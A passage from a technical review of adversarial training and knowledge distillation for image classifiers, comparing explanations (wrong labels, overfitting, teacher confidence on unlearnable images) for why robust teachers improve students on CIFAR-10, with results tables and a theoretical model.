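| Attacked | Attacked | Attacked | 78.86% | 49.79% |
| Clean | Attacked | Attacked | 79.04% | 49.83% |
| Clean | Attacked | Clean | 82.95% | 51.26% |
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Using the teacher's prediction on the clean image as the target beats using its prediction on the attacked image by 1.70 points, but 1.43 of those points come from the attack. The table is therefore weaker evidence against the label-noise argument than the full gap suggests. When the target is the teacher's fixed prediction on the clean image, the attacker looks for changes that move the student away from a sensible answer. If the target is instead the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, the attacker looks for changes on which the student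 and teacher disagree. A change that causes the same error in both then counts for little, which probably makes the attack less useful for training.

The argument is about the label that the student learns for the attacked image, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison. The clean image leads by 0.23 points in those rows, about the difference expected by chance between two single runs. This removes most of the difficulty for the argument but doesn't support it, because the attacked image should lead if the argument is right.

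Other evidence is also mixed. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Maroto and colleagues, students whose teacher was given the attacked image did slightly better than RSLAD students. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the teacher's input may not explain the gap.

The near-tie may occur because a robust teacher makes similar predictions in both cases. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* compares the outputs of ordinary and robust ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images before and after a ten-step PGD attack. The robust network's probabilities changed much less than the ordinary network's, even when the attack succeeded. If the two predictions are nearly the same, it makes little difference which one the student learns.

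This reply creates a problem for the view, because Dong, Liu and Shang treat a robust network's predictions as an approximation of the truth. If those predictions hardly change under attack, then by their own measure the true distribution hardly changes either, and attacks create few wrong labels. The teacher would mostly be correcting the false certainty of hard labels on images that were ambiguous from the start. That is a reasonable account of why soft labels help, but it is very close to the overfitting view, in which the network memorises hard labels for difficult images.

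Alternatively, the attacked image may have the right distribution, but the teacher estimates it badly. Li, Yu and colleagues measured how far a network's confidence departs from its accuracy on images attacked with ten-step PGD. This calibration error rose from 0.18 at the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training to 0.43 at the last. A teacher with an error that large may label an attacked image better by judging the clean version. On this view, the rise would also explain why Lee and Chung found that the last checkpoint was a worse teacher than the best.

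### Correcting the labels during a single run

Two later methods keep the idea of better labels but do without a finished teacher. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (ADR), the averaged copy of the student labels each clean image, and the program mixes this prediction *P* with the hard label **y**:

$$\lambda_i P(x_i) + (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathbf{y}_i,$$

where the weight λ_i starts from a common value λ but falls if the averaged network is wrong. The reduction equals the difference between the probability of the class it prefers and that of the correct class. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the averaged network gives a cat 60% dog and 30% cat. The weight drops by 0.3 to 0.5, and the final label is 65% cat and 30% dog. The correct class always comes out on top.

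Early in training, the averaged network's predictions are unreliable, so ADR begins with a high temperature and a low λ. On CIFAR-10, it gradually lowers the temperature from 2.5 to 2 and raises λ from 0.7 to 0.95. ADR uses the resulting label both to build the adversarial example and to train on that example. The only extra computation is one more forward pass per step.

On ResNet-18, ADR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last. The 1.57-point gain at the best checkpoint is close to the 1.70 points that a finished, tuned teacher added in the experiments of Dong, Liu and Shang. But accuracy with ADR fell 3.2 points between the two checkpoints, compared with 0.25 for their student. A finished teacher seems to prevent the late decline better.

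ADR also includes experiments with TRADES at a range of trade-off weights, with and without the corrected labels. The corrected labels gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that soft labels do more than trade one for the other.

ADR's gain shrinks when training includes other remedies for overfitting, whereas correcting labels that were simply wrong should help regardless of what else training includes. On a ResNet-18 with averaged weights, ADR added 0.92 points of robust accuracy, but only 0.46 when training also made the network resist small harmful changes to its weights. With TRADES and both of those remedies, ADR lowered robust accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. The paper's explanation is that TRADES already trains on softened targets. ADR still helped in the same combination on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, perhaps because a soft label can convey more when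 there are more classes.

Self-Guided Label Refinement (SGLR), the method in *Soften to Defend*, uses both the clean and the attacked image to produce labels. It averages the network's current predictions on the two images, adds the result to a running average of past predictions, and mixes that with the hard label. With SGLR, ResNet-18 reached 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 50.2% at its last, compared with 47.7% and 40.2% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the best checkpoint improved from 22.7% to 27.5%.

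In the same comparison, a student with a finished robust teacher reached 49.1%, and temporal ensembling, which stores predictions on clean images only, reached 50.6%. SGLR's lead over temporal ensembling would make sense if using the attacked image helps, but the two methods also apply their labels differently.

Li, Yu and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. With hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all of its training images, including the mislabelled ones. With SGLR, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels. So a network's own predictions can keep it from fitting wrong labels, but this experiment doesn't show whether attacks create wrong labels.

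Relying too much on those predictions lowers accuracy. When the softened part of the label grew from 20% to 80%, robust accuracy (apparently under PGD) fell from 54.9% to 48.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 69.1%. RSLAD can drop hard labels entirely because its teacher is already fully trained.

### What makes a label correct for a robust student

The comparison of label types by Zi and colleagues limits what "correct" can mean, because the more accurate teacher produced the worst student. As described earlier, their RSLAD students did best with a robust teacher's labels, worse with evenly smoothed labels and worst with an ordinary teacher's. The robust teacher's advantage over even smoothing fits the label-noise argument, because smoothing allows for error without indicating which other classes an image resembles. The ordinary teacher's result is harder to explain this way, since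 ordinary networks are roughly ten points more accurate than robust ones on clean images.

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, examined which parts of a robust teacher's labels matter. The teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks. The student trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, so all its robustness had to come from the labels. The researchers altered the teacher's raw class scores in several ways and trained the student to match the altered scores. They measured robust accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

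| Teacher's scores | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top score kept, the rest shuffled between classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's scores in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Keeping the teacher's top three scores and shuffling the other seven preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, but preserving 99% required keeping the top seven. The student therefore learns, in part, which class comes fourth or fifth for a given image.

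The third row is the most surprising. The teacher misclassified about 19.6% of the training images, and for each of these Seguin and colleagues swapped two scores so that the correct class scored highest. The student then became much more accurate on clean images but lost almost all its robustness. The little robustness left after the shuffling had come from the teacher's mistakes, which still carried information about how classes resemble one another.

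This result fits the general idea that a robust teacher's labels contain information missing from the dataset's labels. But it doesn't fit the specific argument, whose premise is that the dataset's labels are right for clean images and can be wrong for attacked ones. The student was never trained on attacked images, and it lost its robustness when the dataset's labels were restored. The useful labels seem to describe what an image resembles, ignoring details that an attacker can erase. They aren't necessarily closer to what an annotator would choose.

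The result also seems to conflict with ADR and with the tuned labels of Dong, Liu and Shang, which both mix in the hard label to correct the teacher's mistakes. The likely reason is that their students train on attacked images. Such a student can learn robustness from the attacks, so it depends much less on the details of its labels. Zi and colleagues' student still reached 47.88% accuracy under AutoAttack with evenly smoothed labels, which contain no information about resemblance. The extreme sensitivity to labels that Seguin and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over to most second-round training, although the same kind of information may be involved.

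One of their findings does apply here. The student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% with a teacher from epoch 20 but 0% with one from epoch 200, although the later teacher was itself still robust. By then the teacher had overfitted, and the gap between its top two scores on the training images had grown to resemble an ordinary network's, so its labels were almost as certain as the hard labels they were supposed to improve on. Seguin and colleagues think this wider gap is why the teacher could no longer pass on its robustness.

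## The view that the teacher's confidence must match what the student can learn

A fourth explanation of second-round training holds that a teacher helps by being uncertain about the images its student cannot learn to classify robustly, and that confident labels for those images do harm even when they are correct. It starts from cases like the ResNet-18 from epoch 200, which Seguin and colleagues found was still robust although its labels had become too certain to make a student robust. The idea grew out of attempts to understand robust saturation, in which better teachers stop producing better students.

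### Teachers that are too large or make mistakes

Zi and colleagues gave the oldest explanation of robust saturation. They suggested that an overly complex teacher is too hard for a small student to copy, a problem later papers call a capacity gap. If they are right, a teacher the same size as the student is at least easy to copy.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, looked at the teacher's mistakes instead. In ordinary distillation, the images stay the same, so the teacher's accuracy on them does too. In adversarial distillation, the attacked images change with the student's weights, and the teacher never trained on them. Zhu and colleagues tracked a robust teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that it fell during training. The teacher misclassified the attacked versions of more and more images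 that it classified correctly when clean.

Their remedy, IAD, gives the student a second target, which is its own prediction on the clean image. In the version based on ARD, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)) + (1-p^{\beta})\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), S(x)),$$

where *p* is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image, and β is 0.1. If *p* is 50%, the second term has a weight of 0.07. If *p* is 1%, the weight rises to 0.37. The student's own predictions are poor early on, so the second term stays switched off for the first 60 of 200 epochs.

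The teachers in these experiments had the same architecture as the students, so the experiments are further tests of second-round training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack.

| Network and first-round training | Teacher | ARD student | IAD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.66% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 50.17% |
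| WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial | 50.37% | 51.57% | 52.11% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.00% | 52.08% | 52.68% |

IAD beats ARD by only 0.25 to 0.61 points, so unreliable teachers seem to do little harm here. It is also unclear whether IAD's gain comes from correcting for unreliability. ARD gives the teacher only the clean image, so the teacher's labels don't depend on how well it classifies attacked images. The second term in IAD's loss is close to the one in TRADES, which can increase robustness while lowering clean accuracy. With the standard ResNet-18 teacher, the IAD student scored 1.04 points lower on clean images than the ARD student.

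### Why size and mistakes don't explain the failures

In their 2025 paper, Lee and Chung tested both explanations on a much wider range of teachers. They took 15 robust models from RobustBench and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods, training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table shows the RSLAD results for four of the teachers, including the two compared earlier. The last column shows how much the student's accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD fell from its best checkpoint to its last.

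| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Bartoldson2024Adversarial_WRN-94-16` | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| `Rebuffi2021Fixing_70_16_cutmix_ddpm` | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| `Gowal2021Improving_28_10_ddpm_100m` | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10` | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

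The smallest of the four teachers produced the worst student, and the least robust teacher produced the best. TRADES with no teacher reached 46.46% in the same setup, so two of these teachers produced students that scored worse than a model trained without one. Four of the 15 teachers were WideResNet-28-10 networks, and their RSLAD students scored 41.08%, 42.28%, 49.07% and 49.56%. Because these four teachers were the same size, a gap in parameter count can't explain the spread of more than eight points between their students.

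The last column is also evidence against the idea that the student is too small to copy such teachers. The students of the two harmful teachers were more robust earlier in training than at the end. When Lee and Chung averaged the student's weights over the later epochs, students of the Gowal model gained 3 to 6 points under AutoAttack, depending on the method. Averaging shouldn't recover that much if the student were simply too small to learn from this teacher.

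The teachers' mistakes don't explain the failures either. Zhu and colleagues worried about teachers that misclassify images perturbed to fool their own students, but on such training images the Bartoldson model was right 98.7% of the time and the Gowal model 99.4%. Their students were still worse than a network trained without a teacher.

### Attacks that transfer and students that vary

Lee and Chung blame the harmful teachers' confidence on images that the student has attacked, and they relate this confidence to whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. Let δ_S be the change that an attack on the student finds for an image, and δ_T the change that an attack on the teacher finds. They call the image transferable if

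$$\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta_S), T(x)) \geq \mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta_S), T(x+\delta_T)).$$

An image is transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction closer to where the teacher's own worst attack would put it than to where it started. Suppose a teacher gives a clean image a 90% probability of being a cat, and its own attack lowers that to 50%. The image is transferable if the student's attack lowers the probability to 55%, but not if it lowers it only to 85%. In the second case, the two networks probably rely on different features of the image.

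About 98% of training images were transferable for the Chen teacher and 68% for the Rebuffi teacher, but only 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal. Ranking all 15 teachers by this share gives almost the same order as ranking them by their students' average robustness.

The share of transferable images is partly an effect of good distillation, though, because it depends on the student as well as the teacher. When Lee and Chung used stronger attacks to train students of the Gowal model, this share and the students' robustness rose together. Changing only the weight of each image in the loss raised the Bartoldson teacher's share from 20% to 33%. In a more direct experiment, a student of the Bartoldson model trained on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs and then continued on a fixed subset. Continuing on only the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, and continuing on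 the other 45,161 gave 43.05%, compared with 44.42% for all 50,000. The transferable images were worth more per image, but removing the rest didn't improve the student's robustness.

Their other measure asks how much a student's behaviour depends on the particular images it trained on. Let ŷ be a student's prediction on an attacked test image and *y* the correct label. Imagine training many students on different samples of images, and let ȳ be the geometric mean of their predictions, rescaled to sum to one. The average loss then splits into three parts:

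$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)] = H(y) + \mathrm{KL}(y,\bar y) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y,\hat y)].$$

*H(y)* is the uncertainty in the label itself, which is zero for a hard label. The next term is the bias, or how far the average student is from the label. The last is the variance, or how far individual students are from the average one. For example, suppose two students assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to "cat" for an attacked image of a cat, and the rest to "dog". The average student, which is their rescaled geometric mean, assigns 75% to "cat". The average loss is 0.399, of which 0.288 is bias and 0.112 is variance (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

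Lee and Chung estimated the variance by splitting CIFAR-10 into two halves, training a student on each, and repeating this with a new split. The variance was 0.006 with the Chen teacher, 0.027 with Rebuffi, 0.083 with Bartoldson and 0.306 with Gowal. High variance is close to what overfitting means, so these results alone mostly redescribe the failure.

The useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Lee and Chung changed only the labels. They took the Rebuffi teacher, which normally works well, and mixed increasing amounts of the hard label into its predictions. As the share of the hard label grew, the student's variance rose steadily and robust overfitting got worse. The mixed labels were at least as accurate as the originals, and the teacher's size and training hadn't changed, so the labels' added certainty must have made the overfitting worse.

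### Images that a small network fails to learn

Certainty about some images is presumably harmless, since a clear photograph of a truck should get a confident label. Lee and Chung (2026) argue that the harm comes from one group of training images.

To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six methods (standard adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the table above) with ten random seeds each. They then attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD, using each network's best checkpoint. An image counts as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

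| Architecture | Wrong in all 60 networks | Right in all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 (18.0%) | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 (10.4%) | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 (3.4%) | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 (3.1%) | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung conclude that robust classification of some images depends on features that only a larger network can represent. A teacher can therefore be confident and correct about an image because of features that its student cannot represent. This is another form of the capacity gap, in which the teacher and student are mismatched on particular images.

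The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If larger networks could represent more, the number of images that all 60 get right should grow with size, but it is smallest for the largest network. The counts also depend heavily on the training method. With the Chen teacher, all ten WideResNet-34-10 networks got the same 9,682 images wrong, compared with 2,608 for standard adversarial training. A large network trained on hard labels may already have memorised many difficult images by the time its test accuracy peaks, which would shrink its unlearnable set even if it had not learned better features.

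"Unlearnable" is also a strong word for images that a ResNet-18 eventually fits. Lee and Chung randomly shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and ran standard adversarial training on the full dataset. By the end, the ResNet-18 had nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, measured against the shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on test images followed the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of as many learnable images made test accuracy fall sharply.

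The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore helped this network no more than random ones did. This counts against the view that a teacher works by correcting wrong labels. If wrong labels on these images caused the decline, making about nine in ten of the labels wrong should have made it worse. The decline seems to come from making the network fit a label with certainty, whether or not the label is correct.

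### A model in which the student lacks one feature

Lee and Chung turn this account into a theorem about a small artificial problem with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries the signal while the others contain random noise. The signal patch is α*y***u** in a learnable input and α*y***v** in an unlearnable one, where **u** and **v** are different fixed directions and α is the strength of the signal.

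The student has two layers, and its weights can never have a component along **v**, so it can't distinguish an unlearnable input from pure noise. It can have one of two teachers, both of which classify learnable inputs correctly and with high confidence. One teacher can also use **v**, so it is equally confident about unlearnable inputs. The other can't, so it gives each class a probability of exactly 50% on those inputs.

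The attack during training changes only the signal patch, which can weaken the signal from α to as little as α − ε. The student then learns to match the teacher's probability on the attacked input. If the teacher gives the correct class probability *q* and the student gives it probability *s*, the gradient on the student's score is the difference between the two, as in ordinary distillation. Each update therefore pushes the student towards the correct class in proportion to *q* − *s*.

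Most of the result follows from this expression. On learnable inputs, *q* is almost 1. The student starts near *s* = 0.5, and the force fades as it learns to use **u** and *s* approaches 1. On an unlearnable input, the student has no signal to use and stays at 0.5. If the teacher is undecided, *q* is also 0.5 and there is no force. If the teacher is confident, the force is about 0.5 and doesn't fade, because learning **u** doesn't change *s* on this input. The student can then reduce the loss only by memorising the noise in the other patches. Ordinary adversarial training has the same problem because a hard label has *q* = 1.

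The paper proves two results, each with two opposite outcomes. In all four cases, the student learns **u** with high probability. The paper measures error on new learnable inputs, under an attack that can change every coordinate.

| Training | Unlearnable inputs | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | None | Tends to 0 |
| Hard labels | A few | At least about 1/2 |
| Undecided teacher | A few | Tends to 0 |
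| Confident teacher | A few | At least about 1/2 |

An error of 1/2 is no better than guessing. A few bad training inputs can raise the error this far because a memorised noise pattern is spread over a great many coordinates. At test time, the attacker can add a small amount of that pattern to each coordinate of a new input, and together these changes outweigh the signal from **u**.

The proof depends on the order of events. The student's activation function is cubic, so each weight grows in proportion to its own square, slowly at first and then abruptly. Every learnable input reinforces **u**, but each noise pattern occurs in only one input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the ratio between the time needed to memorise noise (*T*₁) and the time needed to learn **u** (*T*₀) is

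$$\frac{T_1}{T_0} \approx N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt{d}}\right)^3,$$

where *N* is the number of training inputs, *d* is the number of coordinates in a patch, and σ_n√*d* is the typical length of a noise patch. The theorem's conditions make this ratio large. Robustness therefore comes first and the damage later, as in robust overfitting. The guarantee for the undecided teacher also has a time limit, but it is longer than *T*₁.

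CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The number of unlearnable inputs can be at most a small fraction of the logarithm of *d*. For *d* = 3,072 that logarithm is about 8, whereas ResNet-18 has 5,217 unlearnable images. The number of coordinates must also exceed the square of the number of training inputs, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. The student lacks **v** by assumption, so the theorem can't show that real networks lack features in this way.

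The restricted training attack is a further weakness. Lee and Chung present it as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking, since the failure happens even when the attacker doesn't change the noise. But such an attack never penalises the student for relying on the noise during training. The real PGD attack changes every pixel, so a network has to memorise each image in a way that survives the attack. Real networks can do this, as the shuffled labels showed, but the theorem doesn't cover this harder kind of memorisation.

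### Evidence from real images

To check the prediction on photographs, Lee and Chung built training sets from images that were learnable for ResNet-18 and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. On each set, they trained one ResNet-18 with hard labels, one with `Gowal2021Improving_28_10_ddpm_100m` as a confident teacher, and one with `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10` as an uncertain teacher. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust overfitting got worse with hard labels and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, robust accuracy on test images stayed stable even at 20%, and accuracy on attacked training images levelled off below 100%, so the student apparently did not fit some of the difficult images.

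This result matches the theory well, but the experiment leaves out the roughly 23,000 images that some of the 60 networks get right and others get wrong. Replacing clear images with moderately difficult ones might also have caused overfitting. The results therefore show that difficult images cause overfitting, but not that there is a separate class of unlearnable images.

The images that a network stops classifying correctly under attack during robust overfitting also behave as the theory predicts. Between the best and last checkpoints of a standard ResNet-18, about 10.2% of test images went from correct to incorrect under 20-step PGD, and 3.3% went the other way. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the newly misclassified images correctly without the attack, so most of the loss was in robustness.

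Varying the attack limit gives stronger evidence. A lower limit makes images easier to learn robustly, so fewer are unlearnable and a teacher's confidence should matter less. The table shows ResNet-18 students' robust accuracy on test images, apparently under PGD, with the same limit in training and testing. The teachers are the four from the first comparison. The number after each teacher's name is its entropy on the unlearnable images, which is higher when the teacher is less certain.

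| Attack limit | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

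The Chen teacher's student leads the Gowal teacher's by 0.7 points when 38 images are unlearnable and by 13.6 points when 5,217 are. The capacity gap between each teacher and the student is the same in every row, so it can't explain why the lead grows. The simpler overfitting view can, because Dong, Xu and colleagues had already found that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation limits. On that view, the uncertain teacher helps by preventing overfitting, and there is little to prevent at 2/255.

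### The entropy criterion

Lee and Chung propose the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images as a way to predict whether it will help. For each image in the unlearnable set *U*, PGD attacks the student to produce *x′*, and the teacher then classifies *x′*. Its average entropy is

$$H(U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\Big(-\sum_{c} T_c(x')\log T_c(x')\Big),$$

where *T_c* is the probability it gives to class *c*. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for an even spread. Training 60 networks to find *U* would be very expensive, so they use the images that a single adversarially trained network gets wrong at its best checkpoint.

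Across 19 published teachers, this entropy had a strong positive correlation with the student's final robust accuracy. The teacher's own accuracy under AutoAttack did not predict the student's robust accuracy, and in one comparison the two were negatively correlated. A version of the measure based on the teacher's confidence had a correlation above 0.9, whether the reference network was trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES.

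They also compared one teacher from each end of the scale across five distillation methods. Both teachers are larger than the related Gowal and Chen models above, so the results aren't interchangeable. The low-entropy teacher was `Gowal2021Improving_70_16_ddpm_100m`, at 0.059, about as certain as a label of 99% for one class and 1% for another. The high-entropy teacher was `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_20`, at 1.882, about as uncertain as an even split between six or seven classes. In the table, AdaAD also gives the teacher the attacked image and uses the teacher to build the attack. IGDM adds a term that matches how the two networks' outputs change with the input.

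| Method | AutoAttack, low entropy | AutoAttack, high entropy | Late decline, low entropy | Late decline, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The high-entropy teacher was 8.4 points less robust than the other teacher (57.71% against 66.10%), but its students were almost ten points more robust. Every method did better with it, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method.

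The AutoAttack figures come from the end of training, so they overstate the difference for anyone who stops early. Under 20-step PGD, the students' final averages were 42.46% and 54.97%. Adding back the late declines gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, if the declines were measured under the same attack. Slightly more than half of the final gap therefore comes from the decline after the peak, which the theory explains directly. The remaining six points or so were already there at the peak, and the theory has trouble explaining them, just as the overfitting view has trouble explaining gains at the best checkpoint.

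The correlation also doesn't show that the unlearnable images matter more than the others. A teacher that is uncertain about them is probably less certain about other images too, and in the 2025 paper the helpful teachers had higher entropy across all the attacked training images. Lee and Chung compare their criterion with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy, but not with its entropy on all training images, which would be even simpler and might predict just as well.

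### Applying this to a second round of training

Most of this work concerns large published teachers, but it suggests an explanation for the original observation. The explanation is an inference from the theory, and the two papers do not establish it. A teacher with the student's architecture, saved at its best checkpoint, has failed to learn the same images that the student will fail to learn. It should therefore rarely be confident on images where the student can match its confidence only by memorising. The last checkpoint has memorised those images and become confident on them, which would explain why it makes a worse self-teacher.

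One result from Lee and Chung counts strongly against the simplest version of this idea. One of their 15 teachers, `Sehwag2021Proxy_R18`, was an ordinary ResNet-18 with exactly the student's architecture and 55.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its students averaged 45.37% across the six methods, lower than the 46.46% of TRADES with no teacher. With ARD, they reached only 42.30%. Students of `Gowal2021Improving_R18_ddpm_100m`, a close variant of ResNet-18, did little better, averaging 46.72%.

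Both of these teachers had trained on millions of generated images, but their students had only the original 50,000. The extra images probably taught the teachers features that a ResNet-18 can represent but can't learn from CIFAR-10 alone. If so, what is "unlearnable" depends on both the architecture and the training data, and a teacher shares the student's limits only if both match. They matched in the original experiment and in Maroto and colleagues' successful second round with a WideResNet-28, where teacher and student both trained on generated images.

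This revision preserves the inference but weakens the claim that limited capacity makes images unlearnable, because a ResNet-18 teacher can't have features beyond the capacity of a ResNet-18.

The helpful teacher in the theorem gives both classes a probability of exactly 0.5 on unlearnable inputs, whereas a real network at its best checkpoint gets these images wrong under attack, and may do so confidently. In the theorem's terms, a teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0 pushes the student as hard as one that gives it 1, but toward the wrong class. A student with only noise to learn from would then memorise the wrong answer.

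A mistake that the teacher and student share may be harmless. If every ResNet-18 tends to misclassify a particular cat as a dog, the student will tend to answer "dog" without memorising anything, so *q* and *s* will be close and the force small. The teacher would then mainly need to agree with what the student would predict anyway, and being uncertain would be only one way to do that. This would fit Seguin and colleagues' finding that a robust teacher's mistakes carried useful information. It would also make entropy an imperfect guide for self-teachers, because judging by entropy would count a confident shared mistake as harmful.

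If unlearnable images were the main source of the benefit, a second round should help ResNet-18 much more than WideResNet-34-10, which has fewer than a third as many of these images. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the IAD student gained 1.96 points over a standard adversarial teacher on ResNet-18 and 1.74 on WideResNet-34-10. With TRADES teachers, the gains were 0.70 and 0.68. The benefit was therefore only slightly smaller on the larger network. This is a rough check, because a larger network can also memorise more easily, which may make each remaining difficult image more harmful.

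## Tests that separate the explanations

All four explanations predict that a student will gain from a robust teacher that has not overfitted, so another successful second round would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ on when the gain appears, which networks get it, and what happens to accuracy on the training images. The papers state few of these predictions outright; most of those in the table follow from the mechanisms the papers propose.

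| | Underfitting | Overfitting | Wrong labels | Matched confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the best checkpoint when the first round has no late decline | Yes | Small | Yes | Small |
| Student's final robust accuracy on training images, compared with the first model's | Higher | Lower | Lower on ambiguous images | Lower on unlearnable images |
| Gain for a network too small to overfit | Largest | None | Much the same as for others | Small |
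| Soft labels with the teacher's uncertainty about each image, but not its ranking of the classes | Keep the gain | Keep the gain | Lose most of it | Keep the gain |
| Labels equally soft for every image | Keep much of it | Keep part of it | Lose most of it | Lose most of it |

"Underfitting" has its textbook meaning here, because any gain at all would confirm the weaker sense.

### Gains without a late decline

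If a teacher helps only by preventing the late decline, it should add nothing where there is no decline. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zi and colleagues, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 trained with TRADES on its usual 100-epoch schedule lost no accuracy under AutoAttack between their best and last checkpoints, yet RSLAD with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher raised their peak accuracy by 2.26 and 3.00 points. On CIFAR-100, the declines under TRADES were only 0.52 points for ResNet-18 and 0.12 for MobileNetV2, and RSLAD with a WideResNet-70-16 teacher raised the peaks by 2.76 and 1.96 points.

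Those teachers were much larger than their students, so these experiments are not second rounds of training. But the gain doesn't depend on a larger teacher. In tests by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, MobileNetV2 also gained about 2.6 points from RSLAD with a TRADES teacher of its own architecture.

The narrow claim that a teacher only prevents the decline is therefore wrong. The broader overfitting explanation is still possible, because a network can overfit without its test accuracy falling. For example, its robust accuracy could rise from 50% to 70% on training images while staying at 49% on test images. The gap would grow by 20 points, but a plot of test accuracy would be flat. Lee and Chung (2026) report a similar result for students of a high-entropy teacher. These students lost only 0.53 points on average after their peak, but finished with robust accuracy 28 points higher on training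 images than on test images.

Whether a decline appears also depends on when training stops. When Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 300 epochs, its robust accuracy fell almost two points from its peak. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on a wide ResNet until it converged, and its error on attacked test images rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The short schedule is a form of early stopping, and the network may have begun to memorise before training ended.

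A better test is to compare networks that decline by different amounts. Dong, Liu and Shang trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, then again with a tuned teacher of the same architecture. The table shows the results under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| Network | Decline without a teacher | Gain from the teacher, best checkpoint | Gain from the teacher, last checkpoint |
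|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 3.09 | 2.06 | 5.12 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 5.93 | 1.70 | 7.38 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 6.25 | 1.88 | 7.67 |
| WideResNet-28-5 | 6.96 | 1.62 | 8.21 |

The gain at the last checkpoint grows with the decline, as it must if the teacher removes nearly all of the decline, but the gain at the best checkpoint does not. Without a teacher, WideResNet-28-5 declined more than twice as much as VGG-19, yet its gain at the best checkpoint was slightly smaller. That difference, 0.44 points, could be chance. TRADES on PreActResNet-18 declined by 2.97 points, about as much as VGG-19, but gained only 0.25 points at the best checkpoint.

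So a second round probably has two effects. It prevents a late decline in robustness, which the overfitting view explains well. It also raises peak robustness by an amount that has little to do with the size of that decline, and most of the disagreement between the views is about this second effect.

### How well the student fits its training images

The riskiest prediction of the textbook underfitting explanation is that the student should classify more attacked training images correctly than the first model did. None of the second-round results described so far includes that measurement, but Lee and Chung report two sets of closely related numbers.

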